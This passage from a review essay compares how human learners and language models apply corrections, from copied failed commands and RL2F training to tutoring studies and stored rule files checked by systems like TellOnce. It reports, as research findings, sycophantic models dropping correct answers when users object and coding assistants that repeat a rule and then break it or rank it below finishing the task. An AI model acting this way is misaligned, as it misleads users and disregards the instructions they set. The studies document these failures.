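- **Copying:** the change from the original input to one with the command and a neutral acknowledgement, which averaged +14.5.
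- **Reading the message:** the further change when an error message replaces the acknowledgement, which averaged +2.8.

Copying therefore accounted for 83% of the rise. In the simulated office, the error message made the command slightly more likely when it should have made it less likely, perhaps because the message repeated the same names. When three of the models repaired Python programs, real error messages did make some of the models less likely to repeat the faulty code, but copying had a far stronger effect.

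Adding explanation made no measurable difference, even when the message named the argument the model should have used. Telling the model not to repeat failed commands made no measurable difference either. Replacing the failed command with a short description of what went wrong removed about three quarters of the effect, and even the note "attempt 1 failed" worked about as well.

Gumaan then let one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, carry out 24 tasks by itself.

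| What happens after a failure | Failed commands that repeated an earlier failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The command and error stay in the input | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat | 24% | 58% |
| A description replaces the command | 16% | 33% |
| The program blocks exact repeats | 8% | 42% |
| The program deletes the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

Deleting the attempt led to by far the most repetition. The model always chose its most likely output, so when deletion restored its original input, it made the same mistake again. Blocking repeats was effective at reducing repetition, but it didn't increase the number of tasks solved, because the model often had nothing better to try. The instruction raised the success rate without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan does not try to explain why.

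One difficulty in correcting models is that naming an error usually means repeating it. Repeating the error did no harm in refutation texts or in Alazraki and colleagues' prompts, where the right answer appeared next to the wrong one. But a very small model may do better if the correction describes the mistake without quoting it.

It isn't clear how far this applies to larger models. Gumaan tested only one family, SmolLM2, at several sizes in the simulated office. Its larger models copied less but didn't read the error message any better. Extending the trend across all six models gives an estimate of the size at which the effect would vanish, but it ranges from 20 to 79 billion parameters depending on which model is left out, and Gumaan argues against relying on it. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether copying contributed to their results, but it could have, since their solvers could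 see every earlier wrong answer and did better when the program rejected repeats.

When an assistant keeps returning to the same bad command, the developer can start a new session that includes the correction but omits the failed attempts the assistant was copying.

### Giving way to a wrong correction

A model can also accept corrections too readily. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with a user at the expense of the truth, for example by abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. This may be partly because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly, and developers train many models on such ratings.

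How readily a model should accept corrections depends on how often they are right. Suppose one model accepts 90% of all corrections, and another accepts 60% of right ones and 10% of wrong ones. Each receives 100 corrections, and every wrong correction targets a right answer. If 80 of the corrections are right, the first model repairs 72 answers and spoils 18, a net gain of 54. The second repairs 48 and spoils 2, a net gain of 46. But if only 50 are right, the first model spoils as many answers as it repairs, while the second still gains 25. An expert correcting a model on familiar work might therefore prefer the first, while someone asking about an unfamiliar subject would be much safer with the second.

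The experiments with solvers measured only how well models accept valid corrections, because the feedback always followed a wrong answer. If a model had changed its answer after any criticism, its score would not have suffered. Jiang and colleagues cite other work in which misleading feedback led models astray, so a higher score on their test wouldn't necessarily mean that a model handles corrections better.

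Wrong corrections are not rare, even from a teacher with the answer key. On trivia and a broad set of exam questions, o4-mini identified bad feedback as the cause of failure for 25% to 31% of the problems that the Claude models never solved. In one example, a homeowner had missed two insurance payments before a fire. The teacher insisted that the insurer's duty to pay depended on those payments, which led away from the correct answer.

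It can also be hard to tell stubbornness from good judgement. In Jiang and colleagues' example of resistance, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. After feedback that wheat was wrong and a hint at another cereal, the model chose wheat again. That is a failure according to the answer key, although many histories of the Green Revolution begin with Borlaug's wheat.

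A developer can test whether an assistant ignores valid corrections or gives in to mistaken ones by correcting it when it is wrong and, in other sessions, objecting just as firmly when it is right. A useful assistant should change its answer much more often when it was wrong. A polite reply to either objection is poor evidence of understanding, as is a student's "yes".

### Training models to use feedback

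Klissarov and colleagues treat the use of feedback as a skill that a model can practise. Their method, RL2F (reinforcement learning with language feedback), turns ordinary problems into tutoring conversations between a student model and a teacher model. Both can be copies of the same model, because the only advantage the teacher needs is access to the solution. If the student's answer is wrong, the teacher gives a hint and the student tries again. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within a fixed number of turns, and 0 otherwise. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make successful conversations more likely.

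The obvious risk is that the teacher gives away the answer. Automatic checks flagged this in only 0.3% of cases in the initial tests of existing models.

After training on mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at solving difficult mathematics problems with feedback. It also made better use of a teacher's hints in subjects it hadn't practised, as the table shows. The middle column gives the results of ordinary training, in which the model had one attempt at each mathematics problem and no teacher.

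| Task, with a teacher's hints | Before training | Ordinary training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5% | 20.5% | 23.6% |
| Competitive programming | 33.3% | 32.8% | 37.0% |
| Language puzzles | 42.0% | 42.4% | 56.0% |

The comparison with ordinary training shows that more practice at mathematics wasn't enough. However, the transfer was uneven, and language puzzles account for about two thirds of the total gain. Klissarov and colleagues also tried ten tasks without a teacher, such as finding a way through a maze or playing Wordle. RL2F gave the best result on seven, but it made the model slightly worse at editing code.

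Klissarov and colleagues think the trained model improved because it became more willing to revise its answers. On the problem where the original Gemini 2.5 Flash kept repeating its formula, the trained version gave a different answer after each hint, and its third answer was correct. They also trained a model to predict the teacher's comments so that it could criticise its own work. It then did better on its own than with a teacher who knew the solution, which surprised them.

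The researchers ask whether the same training could encourage sycophancy, but leave the question to later research. It might, because the teacher in the training conversations objects only when the student is wrong. The student can therefore learn that an objection always means a mistake, when in fact people sometimes object to right answers. Adding lessons in which the teacher objects to a right answer, and rewarding the student for keeping it, might teach the student to check an objection before accepting it.

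A related method teaches models to ask for help. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) trained models in similar conversations and found that practice on mathematics improved their use of feedback on programming, and vice versa. The trained models also did better on tasks where the user revealed essential information gradually. They were less likely to answer too early and more likely to ask for what was missing. To encourage such questions, Cook and colleagues first trained a model on conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with useful questions. Asking these questions is rather like what Person and colleagues' stronger students did when they told the tutor they didn't understand.

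Both methods change a model's weights to make it generally readier to use comments, but each comment is still only an in-context correction. Klissarov and colleagues say they have not yet addressed the problem of turning such short-term adaptation into lasting knowledge.

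## Which corrections carry over to new problems in human learners

The fifth premise is that a correction carries over to all the cases where it applies, and only those. A student may use a correction only on the problem where the tutor gave it. In some studies, feedback left people worse off than no feedback.

Kluger and DeNisi (1996) measured how common that last outcome is by combining 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't. Feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but lowered it in 38% of the comparisons. Chance accounts for some of these. The comparisons averaged about 39 observations each, and roughly one in ten comparisons of that size would show harm even if feedback always helped by the average amount. The rest suggest that some feedback didn't help or did harm.

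Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps when it draws attention to the task and can hurt when it draws attention to the person. A child who hears "that's wrong" may start to worry about looking stupid. Some later evidence fits this. In a study of 101 children, Fyfe and Rittle-Johnson (2015) found that feedback harmed those who already had a strategy for solving the problems. A thesis on the same subject, *Is that correct?* (2015), reports that feedback had positive effects once the experimenter left and only the computer gave it. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies, found that negative feedback reduced people's interest in a task and their sense of competence compared with praise, but the effect was much smaller when compared with neutral feedback or none.

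Worry about looking stupid is unlikely to carry over to language models. The harm that feedback did to children who already had a strategy might carry over, if a comment can disturb a method that was working. For example, an assistant that usually cleans up after itself could start deleting things it used to keep after a sharp complaint.

### Giving the answer or giving the reason

For a long time, research suggested that telling students more than the right answer did little good. Butler, Godbole and Marsh (2012), in *Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback for promoting transfer*, pointed out that most of these studies had ended by asking the same questions again. They ran two experiments in which people read prose passages and then took a short-answer test on the concepts. After each question, some people saw the correct answer, some saw it with an explanation, and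 some saw nothing. Two days later, everyone took a final test that mixed the old questions with new ones.

On the repeated questions, the answer alone worked as well as the explanation. On the new questions, people who had read explanations did better.

Suppose two students working on a passage about baking can't say why dough rises. One gets the feedback "yeast gives off gas". The other is also told that the dough has to be stretchy enough to trap the bubbles. Asked again why dough rises, both write "yeast gives off gas" and get full marks, but only the second student has any basis for predicting what will happen to a dough that is too runny. Repeating the original question can't reveal this difference, because students can pass by remembering the answer. Hausman and Rhodes (2018), in *When Pretesting Fails to Enhance Learning*, found the same problem in a study of questions asked before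 reading. Giving people the correct answers raised their scores when the same conceptual questions came up again, probably because they had memorised the answers.

*Conditions for Effective Learning Without Upfront Instruction* (2025) reports scores from two experiments that taught 597 people to interpret a regression line, the straight line that best fits a set of points on a graph. Some had a lecture with a worked example. The others went straight to practice problems and received either correct answers or explanations of why those answers were correct. In the second experiment, GPT-4o wrote the explanations to fit each person's response.

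The memory questions used a graph of American states' winter temperatures and murder rates. One asked what the line's intercept of 5.58 (its height at zero) meant. The new problems were similar questions about school and college grades, or about petrol prices and road deaths.

| Teaching | Memory, study 1 | New problems, study 1 | Memory, study 2 | New problems, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 46% | 39% | 36% | 36% |
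| Practice with correct answers | 65% | 27% | 45% | 30% |
| Practice with explanations | 64% | 33% | 50% | 39% |

In the first study, people who saw only correct answers scored 19 points higher than the lecture group on memory but 12 points lower on new problems. Someone who tested only memory would therefore have picked the teaching method that transferred worst.

The comparison that Butler and colleagues made has a less clear result here. Scores on new problems were six points higher after explanations than after answers alone in the first study, which was not statistically significant, and nine points higher in the second, which was borderline. The average difference across the two studies is about seven points, with a margin of error of about six. In the first study, the advantage of explanations was about 12 points for people whose confidence beforehand was well above average, and zero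 for those equally far below average.

Butler and colleagues' explanations, like those in the first regression study, explained the right answer and not the learner's mistake. In the terms of the Aberdeen studies, this was closer to reteaching than to error-specific remediation, but in Butler and colleagues' experiments the benefit still carried over to new questions. It is less clear which kind of feedback the second regression study gave, because GPT-4o responded to what each person had written and could address their particular mistake. *Beyond right or wrong* allows a rough comparison between feedback about the response and feedback about the underlying concept. After practice multiple-choice tests, students scored 51.3% on new questions if they had been told only whether they were right, 56.3% if the feedback focused on the response, and 59.4% if it focused on the concept. Both kinds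 of feedback clearly helped more than being told only right or wrong, and the benefit didn't depend detectably on how different the new question was.

These results may reflect recall more than understanding, because an explanation contains more information than an answer, and some of that information may be all a learner needs to answer a new question. *Giving Effective Feedback to Foster Understanding* (Sieck, 2021) quotes Butler and colleagues as saying that the "additional information" in the explanation led to better understanding. But the baking student who predicts that runny dough will stay flat might only be repeating the sentence about bubbles. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Chi and colleagues' eighth-graders gained mostly on questions their tutors had answered for them.

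The finding would apply to a model only if the explanation contained something the model couldn't work out from the answer. Adding "because leftover files are untidy" to "Delete your debug files" probably wouldn't meet that condition, but adding "because a script publishes everything in this folder every night" would. An assistant given the second reason could infer that a customer list is also unsafe in the folder, and that scratch tables in a database don't pose the same risk, even if they are untidy.

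Some corrections have no reason behind them that would help a learner with new problems. Koedinger, Rau and McLaughlin (2023), in *Different Goals Imply Different Methods*, distinguish knowledge that has a rationale from arbitrary knowledge, such as the meaning of a foreign word. If a team writes its dates with the day first merely out of habit, explaining this to an assistant won't help it predict the team's other habits.

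### Knowing a rule and failing to use it

A student who gets a new problem wrong after a correction may have learned the rule but not noticed that it applied. Corral and Carpenter (2024), in *Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation*, call this the inert knowledge problem. In earlier studies, people who had failed a new problem could typically solve it once someone asked them to think about how it related to the examples they had studied.

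Corral and Carpenter ran six experiments on how people learn to recognise a concept in unfamiliar settings. People read descriptions of imaginary studies in fields such as psychology, medicine and food tasting, and learned to tell which were true experiments. In a true experiment, researchers change only the factor they are studying and keep everything else the same. Some people judged each description before seeing the answer, while others saw the answer straight away. Everyone then judged new descriptions, either immediately or up to a week later.

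Explanations generally led to better judgements than answers alone. Having to judge first made no difference, although several theories of learning predict that it should help. Some of the new descriptions in the test were not true experiments, so a student who had learned to say yes to anything with two groups would have lost marks. Most transfer tests, including those in most of the other experiments, check whether learners apply a correction to new problems but hardly check whether they also apply it where it doesn't fit.

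A developer can use a reminder to find out why a correction didn't carry over. If the assistant leaves scratch tables in a database after a correction about debug files, the developer can restart the task and ask it which earlier corrections are relevant. This makes sense only if the correction is still available to the model, in its input or its weights. If the assistant then cleans up, it had the rule but didn't recognize that it applied, so the correction needs a better description of when to use it. If it still doesn't clean up, the developer needs to examine the rule itself.

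### Feedback on steps and feedback on answers

A tutoring program can wait for the final answer or respond to each step. VanLehn's 2011 review compared experiments on both kinds of program, human tutors, and teaching that covered the same content without a tutor. In answer-based tutoring, as VanLehn (2012) describes it, the student works on paper, types in an answer, and gets feedback and hints. In step-based tutoring, the student enters each line of the solution and the program responds to it. Some programs also ask about the reasoning behind a line.

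The University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* gives the review's averages, shown below in standard deviations. The last column shows where a student in the middle of an untutored class would end up with tutoring.

| Tutoring | Gain over no tutoring | Place in the untutored class |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based program | 0.31 | 62nd percentile |
| Step-based program | 0.76 | 78th percentile |
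| Human tutor | 0.79 | 79th percentile |

Moving from feedback on answers to feedback on steps more than doubled the benefit of tutoring, but moving from feedback on steps to a human tutor added almost nothing. This was a surprise because many researchers had assumed that students learn more when a tutor interacts with them more closely. VanLehn (2011) calls this pattern an "interaction plateau" in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors* (ITS stands for intelligent tutoring systems).

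The advantage of step-based feedback is probably that it narrows the search for the error. If a solution has five steps and the student knows only that the answer is wrong, the error could be in any of them, and the student may change a step that was correct. If the feedback identifies the third step as wrong, the student knows which one to change. Step-based feedback also catches a faulty step that happens to lead to a correct answer, which answer-based feedback would reward.

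These averages measure learning in general, so they are weaker evidence about transfer than they seem. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a meta-analysis of 50 evaluations, found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations, but the gain depended heavily on whether the evaluators wrote their own test or used a standardised one. A test written to match the tutor's lessons is closer to the practice problems than a standardised test is. Step-based programs may also differ from answer-based ones in other ways, such as how much help they offer.

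To benefit in the same way, a model would need visible steps that produce its result. A coding assistant's commands meet this condition because each one changes the files that later commands work on. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 did not, so a comment on that step would have corrected something the model never did. Step-by-step supervision, in which developers train a model on judgements of its individual steps, depends on the same condition.

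### Having students explain their own steps

Students can get every step right for a bad reason. In geometry, a student may write that two angles are equal because they look equal in the diagram. The program marks the step correct, and the student keeps a rule that will fail when a diagram is misleading.

Aleven and Koedinger (2002), in *An Effective Metacognitive Strategy*, tried to prevent this with a small change to a Cognitive Tutor for geometry. In two classroom experiments, one group of students solved problems with the tutor as usual, while the other also had to name the geometric principle that justified each step. The program checked both the number and the reason. For example, a student who found a triangle's missing angle by subtracting the other two from 180 degrees would have to cite the rule that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees.

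Students who explained their steps understood the material better and did better on transfer problems. Some of these problems didn't give enough information to find an answer, and students had to say so. Students can't solve these by guessing from the look of the diagram, so the problems test whether they know when a principle doesn't apply. In the second experiment, both groups had the same amount of time and the explainers got through fewer problems because explaining takes time, so practice alone can't account for their advantage.

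In Aleven and Koedinger's experiment, the program rejected wrong reasons, so a student who had been going by appearances found out. The experiment doesn't support asking a student to "explain your thinking" and accepting any answer, because that is a different treatment.

Having a model give a reason would help only if the reason affects what the model does next and a person or program can check it. For example, a coding assistant could name the instruction that permits each deletion before making it, and a program could check that the instruction exists. Even then, the benefit would end with the session unless somebody saved the explanation or trained the model on it.

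### Wrong examples and varied practice

Booth and colleagues' algebra students also explained steps, but in someone else's correct or incorrect solutions. The researchers included incorrect solutions because they reasoned that students must both weaken the faulty rule and strengthen the right one to improve, and that correct examples only strengthen the right one.

Many of the faulty rules were too broad. For example, a student may learn to remove a term by subtracting it from both sides. This works for 3*x* + 10 = 20, but the student may also subtract 10 from both sides of 3*x* − 10 = 20. The rule applies only to positive terms, and seeing it fail on a negative term shows why that restriction matters. To test whether students understood this, Booth and colleagues asked them whether 3 − 4*x* is the same as 3 + (−4*x*), and whether it is the same as 4*x* − 3.

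Exercises in which students explained examples improved their answers to conceptual questions. These students also improved by 10% on solving equations, compared with 5% for the others. The difference was not significant, but the students who explained examples had spent less time solving equations. Explaining incorrect examples in particular led to larger gains on questions from standardised tests. This is good evidence of transfer, because those questions weren't written to suit the project's lessons.

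An incorrect example could help a model in the same way if the model has an over-broad rule and can identify which feature of the example makes the rule fail. If the example differs in two features from cases where the rule works, the model may pick the wrong one. For example, a developer who shows the assistant a wrongly deleted log file should make sure the log isn't also the only file in the folder with a long name.

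Varied practice can also help learning carry over to new problems. In *Beyond Repetition*, Yadav, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) analysed 30,198 interactions by 32 graduate students, and found that students generalised better from questions they met only once than from repeated ones. The sample is small and comes from a single course. Students who meet a question again can recall the answer instead of working it out from the underlying idea, as a new question requires.

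Varied practice can seem less effective while it is going on. In *New Conceptualisations of Practice*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that conditions which slow people's improvement during training often help them perform better afterwards. Mullet, Butler and colleagues, in *Delaying feedback promotes transfer of knowledge despite student preferences*, report that engineering students who got feedback on their homework a week late did better on new exam problems than those who got it promptly, although students believed that prompt feedback helped them more. The Cognitive Tutors' designers, by contrast, found immediate feedback best.

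Variety seems more likely than delay to matter for a model. Either a student or a model can see what five different corrected tasks have in common. A week's delay probably helps students because they return to material they have begun to forget, but a model doesn't forget anything during the delay.

### Skills made of narrow rules

The evidence so far suggests that a good explanation, or the right set of examples, can enable students to apply a correction to problems they have never seen. According to a rival theory, this happens much less than it appears to, because a skill is a large collection of narrow rules that each have to be learned separately.

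Thorndike proposed that learning one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. Singley and Anderson (1989) made this precise in *The Transfer of Cognitive Skill* by treating the shared elements as production rules, which have the form "if this is the goal and this is the situation, do that". People who had learned one line-based text editor, for example, needed little time to learn another, but what they had learned helped less with an editor that worked differently.

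John Anderson's group built the Cognitive Tutors on this theory. *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995), which reviews ten years of the work, describes a skill as thousands of such rules, each easy to learn, and attributes the difficulty of a subject to the number of rules. The group's studies indicated that students did learn in units of this size. With the LISP tutor, errors look irregular when plotted problem by problem, because each new problem brings in new rules, but they fall steadily with practice when plotted for a single rule across all the problems that use it. The tutors' effects carried over to other settings to the extent that students could map the tutor's way of working onto the test.

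The theory also describes how an instance fix differs from a rule fix. Koedinger and colleagues note that the condition that triggers a piece of knowledge can be a single item or a general pattern. "If the problem is 52 − 37, write 15" applies to a single item, while "If the top digit is smaller, borrow from the next column" applies to a pattern. A pattern can also be too broad or too narrow. The algebra students' rule was too broad because it applied to any "term" when it should have applied only to a "positive term". Correcting that condition would fix the students' work on every equation where they use the rule.

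But a pattern may still cover much less than a teacher expects. Borrowing from a zero needs rules that ordinary borrowing doesn't, so a student who has learned to borrow in 52 − 37 and then fails on 502 − 37 may be missing a rule rather than failing to generalise. On this view, what looks like one correction is often several smaller ones, and the tutor has to give each of them.

This affects how to interpret a failed transfer test. Suppose a new problem needs ten rules, and a student applies each of the eight practised rules correctly 95% of the time but each of the two unfamiliar ones only 40% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is 0.95^8 × 0.4^2, or about 11%. If the test marks only final answers, almost nothing would seem to have transferred, even though eight of the ten rules had. Bringing the other two up to 95% would raise the chance of a correct answer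 to 60%.

The theory and the experiments on explanation conflict less than they seem to. Anderson and colleagues distinguish facts, which a person can state, from production rules, which a person can carry out. A student can learn a fact by hearing it, but production rules "cannot be learned by simply being told" and require practice. Butler and colleagues gave people time to think and tested whether they could draw conclusions from what they had read, which mostly requires knowing facts. The Cognitive Tutors taught students to write programs and solve equations, where they had to carry out many steps in order. An explanation may therefore be enough for a student to answer a question about subtraction, but not enough to teach them to subtract.

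Whether a model resembles these students depends on whether its mistakes come from one habit or several. If an assistant leaves behind debug files, scratch tables and test accounts because of a single habit, one correction could cover all three. If it has a separate habit for each, the developer will have to correct each one, and success with debug files will predict little about the others. Testing all three separately, before and after correcting one, would show which is the case.

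A model can also carry out many rules as soon as it reads them. In Anderson's theory, a student can do this too, but has to keep the instruction in mind and work out at each step how it applies. Anderson and colleagues considered that too inefficient, and too demanding of working memory, to support a whole skill. With practice, students turn the instruction into rules they no longer need to look up, whereas a model that reads its corrections from a file has to look them up every time.

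## Whether models apply a correction that is kept as text

*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) is a census of the instruction files that developers keep for coding assistants. Nearly all projects (98.2%) had at least one rule, and the median length was 818 words. About half told the assistant to verify its work before declaring it done.

The model rereads a stored correction in every session, so the correction carries over to new tasks only if the model recognises each time that it applies. In several experiments, models recognised that a stored correction applied to problems on which nobody had corrected them.

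### Correcting the first wrong step

Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, collected corrections for models that solve planning puzzles, such as finding a way through a maze. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes out a plan move by move.
2. A simulator replays the plan and stops at the first illegal move, such as walking through a wall.
3. The simulator works out which moves were possible at that point and adds this information to the model's prompt.
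4. After 60 practice problems, the prompt stays fixed, and the model solves 100 new problems without the simulator.

The simulator ignores later mistakes because they start from a position the model could never have reached. Most of the experiments stored corrections in programming notation, but one used notes in ordinary English. The table shows how Claude Haiku 4.5 did on new maze problems in that experiment.

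| What the prompt contained | Plans with only legal moves | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A drawing of the maze | 26% | 19% |
| The drawing and the notes | 63% | 59% |
| Neither | 4% | 0% |
| The notes only | 55% | 53% |

The problems behind the rise from 0% to 53% all use the same maze and differ only in where the route starts and ends, so the rise may not show wide transfer. Each note concerns one square, and 60 practice problems can produce notes on up to 60 of the maze's 100 squares. The notes may have gradually formed a map of the maze that the model then read.

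BlocksWorld, a puzzle about restacking labelled blocks, has no map to learn. On this puzzle, corrections in programming notation raised the success rate of another model, DeepSeek V3, from 48% to 66%. Five blocks can stand in 501 arrangements, so 60 corrections covered at most an eighth of them. The model must therefore have applied some corrections to arrangements it had not seen. Corrections from the small maze also helped in larger mazes, where the success rate rose from 9% to 31% after 60 practice problems and to 49% after 120.

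These corrections state what was possible at the point where the model went wrong, rather than naming a faulty idea, much as Nicolson's arithmetic program reminded a child to add the carried 1. Kumar and Cohen tested whether it mattered that the corrections came from the model's own errors by replacing them with correct examples from random steps. When the prompt included a drawing of the maze, the success rate was 51% with random examples and 57% with corrections, not a significant difference. Without the drawing, the rates were 8% and 30%. Knowing where the model fails seems to matter most when the prompt gives the model little other information.

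Learning which moves are legal also doesn't teach a model to plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, a legal push can still leave the box stuck in a corner. The share of plans that were legal rose from 19% to 46%, but the share that solved the puzzle rose only from 13% to 20%.

### Correcting answers about clinical trials

In *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about a table of 159 cancer trial records. Some answers depend on facts that aren't in the table, such as what a drug targets, and the system has to work these out from the drug's name. The researchers supplied the right answers to 299 of these questions, as an expert correcting the system might. A language model then wrote short programs that reproduced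 the corrected values, and the system normally kept a program only if it also worked on values held back for testing. The corrections were therefore stored as code, with no natural-language comment.

On 1,201 other questions, the share of correct values rose from 84.6% to 92.6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with corrections from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned more than a list of answers. But it got no better at choosing which trials belonged in an answer, the purpose for which it had stored 72 approved searches.

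This was fairly near transfer, because the new questions belonged to the same 31 families as the corrected ones. Most of the gain came from a few families. Scores rose by more than one point in ten families, including the one on dosing schedules, which went from 21% to 93%. Twenty families changed by less than a point. The last one, on drugs that block the growth of blood vessels, fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a rule it had learned when corrected on a neighbouring family.

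### Turning several explanations into one instruction

In *FLEx*, Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining a few of a model's errors could help it answer many new questions. They grouped the errors by similarity and took a typical one from each group. A person explained each of these errors and revised the explanation until it led the model to the right answer. GPT-4o mini then condensed between 4 and 11 explanations into a short instruction, which the researchers placed in front of every new question.

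The experiment covered 11 models, all now old, and tested them on school mathematics, counterfactual questions (what would have happened if something had been different) and instructions about how to write out reasoning. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with asking the model to reason step by step.

| What the researchers put in the prompt | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
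| A summary of the tested explanations | +7.4 |
| The same explanations in full | −2.0 |
| A summary of correct solutions | −0.7 |
| A summary of explanations that GPT-4o mini wrote and nobody tested | −3.8 |

(Avsian and colleagues give the first figure as 8.95, but their results for the three sets of questions average 7.4.)

The full explanations did harm, as they had for Alazraki and colleagues, who thought explanations tied models too closely to particular mistakes. Condensing them may have removed details that don't apply to other cases. The gain almost disappeared when the researchers picked errors at random instead of taking one from each group.

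The researchers revised each explanation until it worked but did not revise the correct solutions in this way, so the solutions' poor result may not mean that explaining the error is better than reteaching. Summaries based on one set of counterfactual questions improved a Qwen model by up to 8.1 points on new questions from the same set, but by only 1.5 points on average on a different set.

### Models that read a rule and break it

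Zhou and colleagues found that a coding assistant often breaks a rule in its prompt. They went through about two months of one developer's sessions and found 142 cases in which the assistant had done something the developer had corrected. From these they built 19 test tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the final folder was free of debug files. Each task's wording left out the preference it tested, and the stored corrections came only from the other 123 cases. Six models attempted the tasks.

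| What the assistant had | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory program | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, checked during the task | 70.1% |

Without any rules, the assistants failed 68.4% of the checks. Reading all the rules fixed about a third of these failures on balance, and rules with checks fixed a little over half, leaving 29.9% of all checks failed. Some assistants acknowledged the correction, or repeated the rule in their plan, and then left the folder in the wrong state. Others noticed the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. This resembles the failure to use feedback within a single conversation, but here the developer may not be watching.

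One developer's habits aren't enough to estimate how often assistants in general break rules. But selecting the relevant rules worked no better than supplying them all, which suggests that finding the right rule is only a small part of the difficulty.

Evidence from real projects is harder to interpret. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared instruction files with 6,541 changes that assistants had made to code in 268 projects. Assistants followed the instructions more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. Assistants might also have done some of these things without being told, and we can't tell that from records of finished work. Because of the split, the average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether an assistant will follow any particular line in the file,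 so developers need to test each important line separately.

### How TellOnce turns a complaint into a rule

Zhou and colleagues' system, TellOnce, first decides whether a comment should apply beyond the current task. For example, "be detailed this time" doesn't change a stored preference for short answers, but "from now on, be more detailed" does. TellOnce then extracts the behaviour the developer wants, where it applies, and any conditions or exceptions, and must support each change with the developer's own words. It compares the result with its existing rules so that it can add a new exception to the old rule instead of storing a separate rule that contradicts it.

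Next, TellOnce tries to write a check for the rule. A language model makes up examples in which an assistant follows the rule, breaks it, or does something the rule doesn't cover. A second reviewer labels these examples without seeing the intended labels. TellOnce uses the check only if the reviewer's labels match the intended ones and the check gives the right result on every example. In later tasks, the check can stop an action, comment on a file, or send a reply back for revision.

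In a test of whether the rules carried over, simulated users first corrected the assistant during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze the rules and gave the assistant new tasks with no further corrections. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the assistant broke at least one relevant preference. ClawArena tasks involve working with a changing set of files, and MemoryArena tasks involve planning trips.

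| Test and model | No stored rules | All rules as text | Relevant rules as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 34.7 |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0 | 58.7 | 55.5 | 39.2 |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8 | 86.3 | 84.7 | 68.8 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5 | 16.8 | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2 | 16.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
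| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 14.5 |

For the two GPT models, text alone prevented a large share of the violations. Checks reduced violations by about 15 or 16 more points on ClawArena but by at most 3 on MemoryArena, where the text already accounted for most of the reduction. Results on ClawArena varied a good deal between simulated users. The assistants completed about as many tasks correctly with TellOnce as without it.

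Checks have helped elsewhere too. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a system that turns written rules into checks outside the model. It reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were in the prompt. But many rules are hard to check. When Zhou and colleagues tried to write checks for 31 rules, 19 concerned things the program couldn't reliably observe, and only 8 of the other 12 got a check that passed every test. Finding the right rule also becomes harder as rules accumulate. TellOnce selected 93% of the rules a task needed when it had 47 stored, but 80% when it had 497.

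Zhou and colleagues also stored feedback about how to solve coding problems. On new problems, the quality of the assistant's first attempt rose only from 36.4 to 38.2 for one model and from 37.0 to 38.6 for the other. Telling a model what someone prefers seems to carry over more easily than telling it how to program better, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ. Anderson's theory would predict this difference if a preference is a single rule and programming skill consists of thousands of rules.

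### Corrections applied where they don't belong

A model that follows stored text more faithfully may also follow it where it doesn't apply. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a user's stored preferences, such as a taste for jokes and emojis, and asked them to write formal messages to people like a tax official or a loan officer. Some preferences, such as bold type, suited the message and others didn't. One model wrote "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" to a loan officer. All ten models could recall every preference, yet they applied between 38% and 86% of the ones they should have left out.

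Models that applied more of the suitable preferences generally also applied more of the unsuitable ones. Letting a model reason first increased both. Reminding models to use only the preferences that fitted the task worked much better, as the table shows for four models that newer ones have since overtaken.

| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the reminder | Suitable preferences applied | With the reminder |
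|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

The reminder did little harm, so these models could often tell which preferences were unsuitable but didn't use that judgement until asked. Yoon and colleagues included only clear-cut cases, and models may do worse where people would disagree.

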